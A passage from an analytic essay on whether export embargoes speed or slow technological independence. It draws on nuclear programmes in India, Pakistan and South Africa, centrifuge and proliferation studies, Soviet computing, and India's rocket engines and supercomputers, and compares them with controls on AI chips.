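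Khan later recalled in a newspaper article, *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, that when Western countries blocked even harmless items, "we switched over to indigenous production", including of sophisticated electronic and vacuum equipment. This is a direct statement by a participant that the embargoes accelerated domestic production.

Khan also had a great deal at stake in this account, having run the project and received most of the fame for it. The article calls the work an indigenous Pakistani effort and presents Khan's return as the unexpected result of a family holiday in December 1976, whereas NTI dates the return to about 1975. The article does not mention the designs from the Netherlands or the help from China, and much of it claims credit for Khan's laboratory, which competed with the Atomic Energy Commission. It does acknowledge that the project began buying essential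 equipment at the outset.

Still, part of the claim is believable. A project that can no longer buy a component has to make it, find another seller or do without, and Pakistan probably did all three. Khan's statement is fair evidence that embargoes moved some manufacturing to Pakistan, but not that they helped Pakistan get its weapon any sooner. Engineers who had to make their own vacuum equipment had less time for other work, and the project might well have finished earlier if it could have kept buying.

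How long Pakistan took to build a bomb depends on the start and end dates used. Khan claims that the laboratory was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1983 and was ready to test a weapon by mid-1984, about seven and a half years after the project began. Counted from Bhutto's order, the work took more than 12 years instead of the intended three. The first public proof came with the tests of 1998. Khan says Pakistan waited because its leaders did not want to upset the United States, which was sending them weapons and money during the war in Afghanistan. If he is right, continued supply restrained Pakistan in a way that denial had not, although it only delayed a test and did not stop the programme.

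Reliable figures for the cost of Pakistan's weapons programme are hard to find. Bhutto's remark that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get a bomb suggests that cost would not have decided the matter. In civilian nuclear power, by contrast, Pakistan never built a domestic reactor industry comparable to India's, and it bought its later power reactors from China.

### South Africa

The United States was South Africa's most important early supplier. The two countries signed a nuclear agreement in 1957, and an American company delivered the SAFARI-1 research reactor, which started up in 1965 on American highly enriched uranium. American laboratories also trained South African scientists. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *South African Nuclear Program* (2018) quotes the head of the programme crediting its progress "in large measure" to that training.

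South Africa started work on enrichment while this supply continued. *The South African nuclear fuel industry* (Auf der Heyde, 1993) dates the research to 1964 and the first laboratory success to 1967. The cabinet funded a pilot plant in 1969, and construction began in 1971. The United States did not refuse to send more fuel for SAFARI-1 until 1976, and in 1978 it passed a law against nuclear trade with countries that had not accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms. The pilot plant project was therefore seven years old when the embargo began, and the plant started producing a year or two later.

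The pilot plant later supplied the material for six nuclear weapons. It is less certain whether the decision to make them came before the American cutoff. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, dated the decision to 1974, a former head of the nuclear corporation to 1977, and officials of the state arms company to 1978. If either of the later dates is right, denial could have contributed to the decision. NTI lists the United Nations arms embargo, the country's growing isolation and the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola among the reasons for its leaders' insecurity. An embargo can lead a government to want a bomb by making it feel threatened, which is a different mechanism from raising the price of imports.

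South Africa's plants for making power-station fuel are the clearest case of building after a cutoff. In 1977, the year after the United States stopped supplying fuel, the government told its Atomic Energy Board to prepare to supply Eskom, the state electricity company, which had just ordered two French reactors for Koeberg, near Cape Town. The board began building a larger enrichment plant in 1979 and a fuel assembly plant in 1980. South Africa produced its first fuel for SAFARI-1 in 1981, five years after the cutoff. It delivered the first assemblies to Koeberg in 1988, 12 years after the cutoff, and a full load in 1989.

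Even here the idea was older than the embargo. Since 1970 officials had wanted a large commercial plant to sell enriched uranium abroad, and had looked for French and German partners. The foreign money never came, and denial reduced the project to a plant for domestic use, less than a tenth of the planned size. Denial may have made the government more determined to have some plant, but it also made the plant much worse.

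### What South Africa's fuel cost

Auf der Heyde's study is unusual because it compares an embargoed country's production costs with world market prices. According to its summary, South Africa's average costs in 1988–92 were between ten and twenty times the market price, excluding the cost of building the plants. In the detailed figures, converting uranium into a gas cost about 10 times the market price, enriching it about 19 times, and making fuel assemblies about 8 times.

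These figures are simple averages of each year's cost per unit, so they give a very expensive first year as much weight as any other. In 1989 the enrichment plant ran for a full year but produced very little, at 7,400 rand per unit when the market price was about 157 rand. Total spending divided by total output, which can be calculated from the same study, is a better measure of what the country paid. The table shows both measures as multiples of the market price.

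| Step | 1988–92, average of yearly costs | 1988–92, total spending over total output | 1993 | 1993, including the cost of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 10.5 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Enrichment (from 1989) | 19.2 | 10.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Fuel assemblies | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

On the second measure, running costs by 1993 were two to four times the market price. That is still a very large premium, but "ten to twenty times" overstates it. Much of the improvement came from using the plants more. The enrichment plant produced about ten times as much in 1993 as in 1989, while its spending rose by a quarter.

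The market price is also a harsh standard, because the world had far more enrichment capacity than it needed and prices had collapsed. In 1993 the American supplier was asking just over $100 per unit when the market price was about $70, so a customer with a long-term contract could easily have paid more than the market price. On the other hand, Auf der Heyde suspects that the data, which came from the state nuclear corporation, were biased in its favour. They were also inconsistent: one of its managers claimed in mid-1993 that the enrichment plant had produced 734 tonnes of enrichment work, while the figures given to Auf der Heyde implied only 697 by the end of that year.

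The government paid most of the bill. Its support for the nuclear corporation peaked at 705 million rand in 1987–88, which was 92 per cent of the minerals and energy department's budget. The larger enrichment plant alone had cost 785 million rand to build. Eskom also had to buy the corporation's fuel at two to four times the market price. Auf der Heyde estimates that this cost Eskom at least 220 million rand over about five years, and assumes that electricity customers ultimately paid it.

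A country can afford this sort of premium because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. By 1993 the state was subsidising the fuel plants by almost 300 million rand a year. If Koeberg's two reactors ran at 70 per cent of capacity, the subsidy would be less than three South African cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a little over five cents for Eskom's cheapest rate for large customers. That was expensive, but a government that expected to lose its foreign fuel might still have preferred it to two idle reactors.

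Once that fear had gone, the industry was hard to justify. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the United States lifted its embargo on South African uranium the same year. The nuclear corporation admitted that the enrichment plant could never run commercially and recommended closing it by March 1996. South Africa abandoned enrichment, though parts of its nuclear industry have since lobbied to bring it back. In economic models, experience makes a domestic industry hard to dislodge. South Africa's experience lowered costs a lot, but not enough for the industry to survive the return of cheap imports. Supplier leverage that has decayed can recover if the domestic substitute is poor enough.

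### Acceleration in the three programmes

India, Pakistan and South Africa all decided to build before the embargoes, which contradicts the simplest version of the acceleration argument, that denial prompted those decisions. India chose a reactor it could build itself ten years before its embargo. Pakistan decided to build a bomb more than two years before the controls that followed India's test, and South Africa funded enrichment seven years before it lost American fuel.

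But a government can also respond to an embargo it expects. Bhabha assumed in his plan that the great powers would guard their nuclear secrets, and South Africa had been losing international support over its racial policies since the early 1960s. If fear of a cutoff helped to start these programmes, the threat of denial sped up the loss of leverage before the denial itself began. The dates do not rule this out, but they are not enough to determine how much of the motive was fear of a cutoff rather than the wish for a weapon, for prestige or for a profitable export.

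South Africa's power-station fuel is the strongest evidence that denial itself brought independence forward. Eskom had no commercial reason to buy domestic fuel at several times the world price, and the state gave up enrichment soon after the embargo ended. With secure supplies throughout, South Africa might have taken much longer than 12 years to make its own power-station fuel, or might never have done so. The main reason for doubt is that South Africa had wanted an export plant since 1970, and with foreign partners that plant might have opened earlier and been much cheaper to run.

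The embargo's effect on India is harder to judge. Canadian engineers would probably have helped India build better reactors sooner, and the poor performance of its early reactors suggests that losing this help mattered. But India bought Russian reactors when it could, so it might have imported more and built less if the whole world market had been open to it. Most likely, the embargo made India independent somewhat earlier but left it with less nuclear electricity in the meantime. This depends on what India would have done without the embargo, and someone who gives more weight to Bhabha's plan could reasonably conclude that the embargo only slowed India down.

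Pakistan's case is better evidence that embargoes delay a weapons programme than that they accelerate one. The controls held up its plutonium route for many years, and the faster route depended on knowledge that had already left Europe. Switching to making its own components may have left Pakistan less exposed to later embargoes, but there is no evidence in the record that the switch led to a weapon sooner.

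All three cases are also among those where denial looks weakest, because each state wanted weapons badly enough to accept almost any hardship, and each succeeded. States that gave up under an embargo, or never started because of the likely difficulty, leave far less of a record. All three states also bought some of what they needed abroad despite the controls, so the 9 years India took to build a reactor and the 12 South Africa took to fuel one show how long it takes under a leaky embargo. A tighter one might have taken longer to overcome. A better estimate of acceleration would require a comparison with countries that wanted a nuclear industry and kept their suppliers.

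## Comparisons across nuclear programmes, and the new nuclear suppliers

India, Pakistan and South Africa all built nuclear weapons, so their histories are a poor guide to how nuclear embargoes usually end. Suppose suppliers refuse a technology to 40 states, of which 30 give up and ten build it themselves. Studying only those ten would suggest that denial never works, although the other 30 never got the technology. It would also be a mistake to credit denial with all 30, since some of them may not have wanted the technology very much.

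Egypt is one of the states missing from the usual histories. From the 1960s it asked the Soviet Union and then China for help with sensitive nuclear technology, and both refused. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, reports that Egypt still had only a rudimentary civilian programme about four decades later.

### Twenty centrifuge programmes

One of the widest comparisons covers the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for power stations or weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries to argue that nearly every state could now build the basic version. Kemp gives more detail in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Specialists usually draw their lessons from the most recent weapons programmes, and Kemp warns in the chapter that choosing cases by their outcome leads to mistakes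 about causes.

Kemp classed the programmes by the type of machine they started with and by whether they had foreign help in reaching a usable design. Seventeen of the 20 started with simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover, and 14 developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign help. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a review of Kemp's article by the former British ambassador Jenkins, puts the latter figure at 13. In the programmes Kemp could date, reaching a design ready for mass production took an average of 25 months, give or take 11. Australia's programme, the slowest of those without foreign help, took almost six years, but it never had more than six staff.

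Programmes described as succeeding "without foreign help" could still draw on published foreign research. Between 1958 and 1960 the US government released reports on the basic design, and almost all the later programmes used them. It then classified further research and persuaded other Western programmes to do the same, but within a decade nine countries had succeeded. Denial failed partly because it began after the reports had been released.

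Kemp's conclusion depends on a chain of premises:

1. The job has not changed. A centrifuge that was good enough to make bomb material in the 1960s is good enough now.
2. The basic design information is public.
3. The simple machine needs hardly anything that suppliers are able to withhold.
4. Engineering skill and ordinary manufacturing tools have improved almost everywhere since the 1960s.
5. Rising skill eventually overtakes a fixed requirement, and from then on a refusal to sell cannot stop a country from building the machine.

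In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technological barrier to the bomb disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. On this account, getting the bomb now depends on whether a state wants it and can organise the work. Kemp therefore wants governments to do more to address the fears and ambitions that lead states to want nuclear weapons. Kemp would still keep the controls, since they make the work harder and limit access to high-performance machines.

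The first three premises have good support. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that around 1960 American officials and their contractors already thought a determined country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, although they expected complex technical problems.

The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is weaker. All 20 countries acquired centrifuges, so Kemp's sample has some of the selection problem it was meant to avoid. It is good evidence of how long success took, but not of how often attempts failed. Many of the countries, including Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Sweden and Italy, were also rich and industrial. Few poor countries have tried it alone, so Kemp's claim that many or most developing countries could do the same relies heavily on how small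 the early teams were.

If Kemp is right, suppliers lost this leverage mainly because engineers in countries such as Brazil and India became more skilled over time, as they would have whatever the exporters did. The study is therefore evidence that denial stops working when the technology does not advance, but it provides little evidence about whether denial speeds up the loss of leverage.

### Why so few states have the bomb

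In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans found that nuclear weapons have spread more slowly over time, when they should have spread faster if making bomb material has become so much easier. He examined 17 dedicated weapons projects, including those that failed. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years on average.

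With only three cases, one can change the average a lot. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, so leaving out North Korea lowers the average from about 17 years to 11.5. The fall in the success rate, from seven out of seven to three out of ten, is more convincing. Hymans admits that every list of past weapons projects is unreliable, but says that the other available lists show the same trends.

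In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Hymans argues that export controls cannot be the main explanation for the slowdown, because Western states became serious about enforcing them only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after it began. This probably understates earlier denial. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* (2025) notes that a French project to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium ended in 1978, during the period when Hymans considers the controls weak.

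Hymans puts most of the blame on management. Weapons projects need large numbers of scientists to cooperate and to report problems honestly, and rulers who run everything by fear make both difficult. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the Iraqi programme, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist expected it to take two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. The son-in-law gave him 45 days, and a costly part cracked on the first test run. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without making any weapons-grade uranium.

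War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* offers a political reason for such behaviour. Dictators who rule personally weaken state institutions to keep power in their own hands, and then lack the ones they need to run a complicated project. Hymans's contrasting case is China, where Mao Zedong wanted the bomb badly but the official in charge, Nie Rongzhen, had the freedom to manage the scientists well. The Carnegie Endowment's (2013) review of Hymans's book accepts that good management matters, but notes that Hymans aims to prove a much more ambitious theory about what makes weapons projects efficient.

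Hymans's theory has a weakness that is hard to remove, because a project that fails will look badly managed afterwards and, as he concedes, the quality of a state's institutions is difficult to measure. Some of the failures also have other explanations. South Korea gave up under pressure from the United States, which it depended on for its security, and protection is much harder to replace than a machine. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Syria could not rebuild it alone.

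Lack of desire for nuclear weapons explains much more. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of building weapons. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, thinks that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany never went beyond exploring the idea because they had no clear reason to. Jenkins points out that almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggests that its members see a mutual benefit in avoiding an arms race with their neighbours.

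Lack of desire is probably the main reason so few states have the bomb, since many more could have built one. Among the states that did try, poor management seems to have done more damage than denial. But denial does more harm when a project is badly run, because the project may never recover from losing a supplier, whereas a well-run one can make the missing part or find another way. Kemp makes a similar point about Libya and possibly Iraq, where controls made internal weaknesses worse.

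Whether a government wants nuclear weapons also depends partly on technology denial. A government that expects to spend 20 years developing a weapon and to lose most of its foreign trade may decide that it does not want one. This effect cannot be seen in Hymans's 17 projects, because all of them belong to states that decided to go ahead.

### Whether foreign help raises the odds

Studies of nuclear assistance provide indirect evidence about technology denial, because if foreign help makes a state more likely to get the bomb, refusing that help should make it less likely. Kroenig compared states from 1945 to 2000, controlling for industrial capacity and reasons for wanting weapons. He found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive help, which includes enrichment technology, plants for extracting plutonium, and weapon designs.

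Kroenig thinks foreign help works because the recipient gets a proven design, learns from experienced staff, spends less, and finishes before other governments can organise against it. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, and Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three (Israel, China and Pakistan) had sensitive help, which is a small number on which to base a statistical result. The suppliers also did not choose recipients at random. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, and that states were more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy already has a strong reason to want the bomb. Statistical controls can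 allow for some of this, but they are unlikely to capture everything a supplier knew about its customer's determination.

Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and argues that suppliers used them to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also used them to strengthen other democracies. States that received civilian nuclear assistance may therefore differ from other states in who their allies and enemies are, and in whether they are democracies.

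*Supply to Deny* argues that research linking nuclear assistance to weapons has overshadowed supply's role in preventing proliferation. In one example from the history in Kemp's chapter, the United States promoted power reactors that were poorly suited to making weapons-grade plutonium but needed enriched fuel. In the 1950s and 1960s, customers could in practice buy that fuel only from major nuclear powers such as the United States and the Soviet Union, so the sellers had some control over what their customers did.

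That control gave customers a reason to enrich their own uranium. Several countries began centrifuge programmes with self-sufficiency as the stated aim, and in 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium, which made the risk of dependence look more real. But of the nine programmes that Kemp dates between 1960 and 1979, seven (in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy and India) had begun before 1973, so dependence itself, or an interest in weapons, must have been enough to start them.

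### Trade among developing states

Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, divide nuclear suppliers into two tiers. The first tier is the states in the formal exporters' groups and companies based in those states, and the second is all other suppliers, including developing countries that trade nuclear and missile technology with each other. In 1990 analysts could argue that second-tier suppliers sold mostly simple goods and sold them cautiously. By 2004 Braun and Chyba thought both claims were plainly wrong. They predicted that networks of developing countries trading with each other, which they call "proliferation rings", would eventually make export controls irrelevant unless checked, because members could get everything they needed from each other.

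Kroenig describes much of the spread of nuclear weapons as a chain of assistance, in which some recipients later became suppliers.

| Supplier | Recipient | Main period of help | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China | 1958–60 | First test in 1964 |
| China | Pakistan | 1981–86 | First weapon in about 1990, tests in 1998 |
| Pakistan | Iran, Libya and North Korea | 1987–2002 | Libya gave up in 2003, North Korea tested a plutonium device in 2006, and Iran built a large enrichment programme |

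Pakistan is the clearest case of a denied state that became a supplier. It could not make many of the parts it needed, so A. Q. Khan built a network of foreign engineers and companies to get around export controls. Engineers from several Western countries, especially Germany, helped with Pakistan's own programme and then with many of its sales to others. Denial probably helped create this supplier, since Pakistan would have had less need for a secret purchasing network if it could have bought openly.

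Pakistan and North Korea apparently bartered centrifuge technology for missile technology, since neither could easily buy what it wanted from first-tier suppliers. Officials quoted by Braun and Chyba date the relationship to as early as 1993, when Pakistan received plans for a North Korean missile. Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. It was short of hard currency, and that year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge technology to North Korea, which had frozen its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States.

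Yet Khan's network may have done its customers more harm than good. Montgomery points out that Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a design that its European developers had already abandoned. The plans also came without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and cannot fully write down. Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simple machines themselves took an average of two. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems. According to Hymans, Libya bought everything Khan offered, and in 2003 inspectors found much of it still in the original packing crates.

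Khan's customers also became easier to find. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying parts they had tracked from the factory. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges through the network was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

That conclusion goes too far. The two-year average comes from countries that succeeded, many of them with stronger industries than Pakistan's, so Pakistan might well have needed more than two years working alone. Kemp allows that foreign help may have won some programmes more money and political support. North Korea chose a better design than Iran and Libya did and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Iran also improved on what it bought. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* reports that by early 2025 the advanced machines enriching uranium at Iran's declared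 sites outnumbered those of the original type. The network was a slow route to a first weapon, but two of its three customers used it to start industries that no longer needed Khan.

Braun and Chyba's larger prediction has not come true so far. Governments broke up the network, and North Korea is the only one of its customers to have tested a weapon. Its first test used plutonium from its own reactor. This is only partial evidence against the prediction, which was about what would happen if nobody intervened. But it suggests that a new producer has to supply working goods, and teach people to use them, before it can reduce the older producers' leverage by much.

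### China's reactors in Pakistan

China has done both in Pakistan, selling it complete power reactors. The first contract, for a 300-megawatt reactor at Chashma, dates from 1990, and the reactor started up in 2000. China signed a contract for a second that year. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, which should have ended the sales, because Pakistan does not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. But in 2010 China signed a contract for two more reactors, arguing that its earlier agreements covered them. It then supplied two much larger reactors at Karachi under contracts signed in 2013, and construction of a fifth reactor at Chashma began in December 2024.

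Pakistan now has six working reactors, all supplied by China, with a combined capacity of about 3,260 megawatts. Nuclear power supplied some 17 per cent of its electricity in 2023. China also lent most of the money for the reactors. For the third and fourth Chashma reactors, it agreed to provide 82 per cent of the financing in 20-year, low-interest loans. International inspectors have access to the power reactors, but Pakistan did not have to open its weapons plants to inspection to get the reactors.

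One seller was therefore enough to defeat the club's main condition, although every other member kept the embargo. The club had weakened its own position by exempting India in 2008. That October, Pakistan presented a new agreement with China as an answer to the American deal with India, and the World Nuclear Association says Chinese cooperation has deepened since.

The first Chashma reactors were far smaller than those other countries were selling. A buyer that the leading suppliers refuse to serve must often choose between an inferior product and none. A new producer can therefore win such customers long before it catches up with the leaders.

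Chinese supply has also given Pakistan less reason to build its own industry. In 2006 Pakistan announced a $1.2 billion complex to make fuel for civilian reactors. China has since promised fuel for the lifetime of the newer reactors, nominally 40 years at Chashma and 60 at Karachi. The World Nuclear Association doubts there is any point in proceeding with the complex. India, which had no comparable supplier, built most of its own reactors. Pakistan still depends on foreign supply, and China is now the supplier with leverage over it.

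### A fixed target and a moving one

Nextgov's *Expert* quotes Kemp's observation that weapons technologies "have remained static, whereas the indigenous capabilities of states have steadily grown". This describes nuclear weapons reasonably well, because a 1960s centrifuge can still make the material for a bomb.

AI chips are different because their users compete with each other. A ten-year-old chip may work as well as it did when new, but a company that trains AI models on it has to compete with companies using the latest chips. A country trying to replace the leading supplier has to reach a standard that rises every year.

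Suppose a country has a quarter of the capability it needs to make a product, and its capability grows by 5 per cent a year. If the requirement is fixed, the country meets it in about 28 years. If the requirement grows by 3 per cent a year, this takes about 72 years. If the requirement grows by 5 per cent a year or more, the country never meets it.

The contrast depends on what the buyer wants the product for. A utility choosing a centrifuge plant to produce cheap reactor fuel also faces a moving target, because it must compete on cost. Some chip users, such as a government that needs only enough computing power for a particular weapon or AI system, have a fixed target. But for buyers who need to keep up with the best AI developers, Kemp's date for the end of the centrifuge barrier doesn't help predict when the chip barrier will end.

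## Soviet computers, Indian rockets, satellites and drones

The Soviet Union spent four decades under CoCom's embargo trying to match Western computers, and never did. This is good evidence that a large country with excellent scientists can fail to replace an imported technology, but weaker evidence that the embargo caused the failure, because Soviet industry also did badly with the Western technology it obtained.

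### How far behind Soviet computers were

The standard measure of the Soviet lag in computers was the delay between the first delivery of an American computer and the first delivery of a Soviet equivalent. By this measure, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at four to six years in microprocessors and minicomputers, seven to eight in mainframes (the large machines used by banks and ministries), and about ten in magnetic disks. First deliveries understated the gap, and including quantity, quality and cost added about four years to the mainframe lag. Firms outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

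The first generation of the main Soviet mainframes, the Ryad series, copied IBM's System/360, and the second copied its System/370. Copying saved Soviet engineers most of the work of writing software. Each generation reached customers seven to eight years after IBM's, so the gap stayed roughly the same.

This was a failure for some users but not for others. The CIA believed the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, while everyone else faced shortages and delays. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, reports a similar later claim by Russian specialists that clever algorithms made up for weak machines in the most important applications.

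The Soviet lag was greatest in the most advanced computers and chips. American customers received the first commercial supercomputer, the Cray-1, in 1976. According to *Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott, 1993), the most likely Soviet equivalent, the El'brus-2, entered volume production only in the second half of the 1980s. By the early 1990s Russian plants still could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, when leading American chips had well over a million.

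### The embargo and the Soviet economy

The CIA's main list of reasons for the Soviet lag in computing includes central planning, production quotas that took priority over quality, secrecy that led engineers to duplicate each other's work, and design institutes cut off from the factories. It does not include export controls. Soviet officials also worried that computers might help opponents of the regime.

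One legal purchase supports this explanation. A Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union a complete factory for plated-wire memory, an early form of data storage. It handed the factory over in Yerevan in December 1976, having stopped making that kind of memory itself the same year. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, about 4 per cent of capacity, reportedly because the quality of Soviet metals was too poor.

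The United States also relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) points out that the technology gap did not close in between. This is some evidence that the embargo was not the main obstacle, but the relaxation was only partial, and Wolcott found that Soviet supercomputer projects typically took five to ten years, so a decade was long enough for only one or two generations of machines.

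Some evidence suggests that the embargo did hold back the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, cites the economist Philip Hanson's conclusion that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. It also cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, that the controls contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. The estimate doesn't show how much of that lead the controls caused, and Mountain was not a neutral judge of a program he ran.

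Soviet bloc theft of Western technology provides better evidence. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisition of this technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. If so, Soviet engineers covered about 16 years of Western progress in ten. The department wanted stricter enforcement, which gave it a reason to favour a high estimate of the effect, but the CIA also put the American lead in microprocessors at 4–6 years in 1985.

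The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson studied East German espionage by comparing the information that informants sent home with productivity in each industry. According to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2020), they estimated that East German productivity would have been 10.3 per cent lower in 1989 without the spying, and that espionage raised productivity in electronics by 41 per cent. These estimates suggest that a planned economy could benefit from Western technology, and that an embargo with fewer leaks would have held East Germany back further. They do not measure the harm done by the actual embargo.

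None of these studies could separate the effects of the embargo from those of the Soviet system, partly because each made the other worse. Wolcott describes Soviet computer designers as captive customers of one or a few domestic factories for many critical parts. If a supplier was late, they had to wait, appeal to a ministry or make the part in-house, whereas a Western designer could go to another supplier. Both Western controls and the Soviet Union's own security policies closed off foreign suppliers, so lifting CoCom's rules might not have been enough to give Soviet designers access to them.

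An invented example shows why the blame for a delay cannot be neatly divided between an embargo and bad management. Suppose a new computer takes 4 years in a well-run industry that can import parts, 6 years if the industry is either badly run or unable to import, and 12 years if it is both. The total delay is 8 years. Ending the embargo alone would save 6 of them, and so would fixing the management alone. Someone who studies only one of the two problems could therefore blame it for three-quarters of the delay.

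Historians disagree about how much Western export controls held back Soviet computing. In *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) argues that the controls and the Soviet responses to them together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. Levin, Hsu and Cho report that even studies designed to find an effect of export controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of one. The Soviet system was probably the main cause of the lag, since the lag persisted even where the embargo leaked or did not apply. The controls probably added some years to it in the most demanding kinds of computing, where designers needed the best components.

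The Soviet case offers little evidence that denial speeds up independence. Soviet computer makers had a captive market for decades but did not become competitive. By the end of 1992, orders for domestic supercomputers had fallen to almost nothing, and some owners were scrapping El'brus machines for their precious metals. The collapse of the Russian economy explains much of this, but few customers who had to pay for their own machines wanted domestic ones.

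### India's cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other engines do, so rockets often use one in the upper stage to carry heavy communications satellites to high orbits. In January 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy such engines from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected that the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies.

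In July 1993 Russia gave in and agreed not to transfer the technology, but it still sold India seven finished cryogenic stages. ISRO started its own project the following year. Its first flight with a domestic cryogenic stage failed in April 2010, and the first success came in January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia's decision.

By then the engine was far behind the most advanced technology. The United States had first flown a cryogenic upper stage successfully in 1963. India's 2014 rocket carried a satellite of about two tonnes, while Europe's Ariane 5 could carry around ten tonnes to a similar orbit. A larger Indian engine reached orbit in 2017 and raised the country's capacity to about four tonnes.

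With Russian help, India would probably have been making these engines much sooner, perhaps by about 2000. If so, denial delayed independence by over a decade. Russia's sale of finished stages also made the domestic engine less urgent, because India could fly its rocket with them from 2001. One would expect this when a supplier sells a product but withholds the means of making it. The embargo did not cause all of the delay. In 1994 Indian police arrested the head of the cryogenic project on spying charges that later proved baseless.

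Goswami argues that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage, and cites India's space programme as evidence that solutions developed under constraint can eventually outperform established ones. That claim is too strong for cryogenic engines, because India still paid for a European rocket in 2018 and an American one in 2024 to launch satellites too heavy for its own. But India has become a new producer with customers abroad. In 2022 and 2023, three decades after the refusal, its larger engine helped to launch 72 satellites for the British company OneWeb, which had lost access to Russian rockets after the invasion of Ukraine.

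### Indian supercomputers built from British chips

India developed its own supercomputer much faster. In 1987 the United States refused to sell it a Cray X-MP/24, fearing that India would use the machine for weapons research, and offered a less powerful model for weather forecasting. India set up a computing centre, C-DAC, in 1988 to build its own machine. C-DAC produced the PARAM 8000 in 1991, four years after the refusal.

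C-DAC used transputers, British chips designed to work together in large numbers, rather than making its own processors. Goodman and colleagues explain that suppliers could not easily keep these chips from anyone, because manufacturers had made over a million and the main distributor had an office in India. Each chip also had its communication links built in, so the only practical way to stop a buyer from joining them into a larger machine was to keep the chips physically apart.

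The US National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) had drawn the same distinction between goods that suppliers can track and goods that they cannot. The panel considered supercomputers controllable because they were large, sold in tens or hundreds, and needed the maker's support for years. A product became a commodity, and effectively uncontrollable, once it met six of eight tests, which included a million units produced, a price below $25,000 and sources in at least two countries outside CoCom. India's engineers got around the control on supercomputers by assembling many small chips that were nearly commodities.

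The PARAM 8000 had a theoretical peak of about a billion calculations per second, while the Cray C90, launched the same year, could do about 16 billion. In practice the gap was probably wider, since programs that run on many small processors at once are hard to write. Goodman and colleagues thought that for machines with hundreds or thousands of transputers, software was a bigger challenge than hardware.

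India got around the refusal without becoming self-sufficient. It still depended on foreign chips, and it went back to buying complete machines when it could. In 2018 its fastest supercomputer was a Cray. American leverage over supercomputers therefore weakened quickly but did not disappear, and a new restriction on advanced processors would still have hurt India.

Soviet designers in the 1980s had much less access to this shortcut, because Western components were largely off limits to them and the transputer was new. After the Cold War, many of their successors also turned to transputers and formed a Russian Transputer Association.

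### Satellites after 1999

In the mid-1990s American satellite companies helped China investigate why rockets carrying their satellites had failed. Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles, so it moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of munitions governed by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR, effective March 1999. Even a foreign satellite with a single controlled American part then needed State Department approval, which effectively kept such satellites off Chinese rockets.

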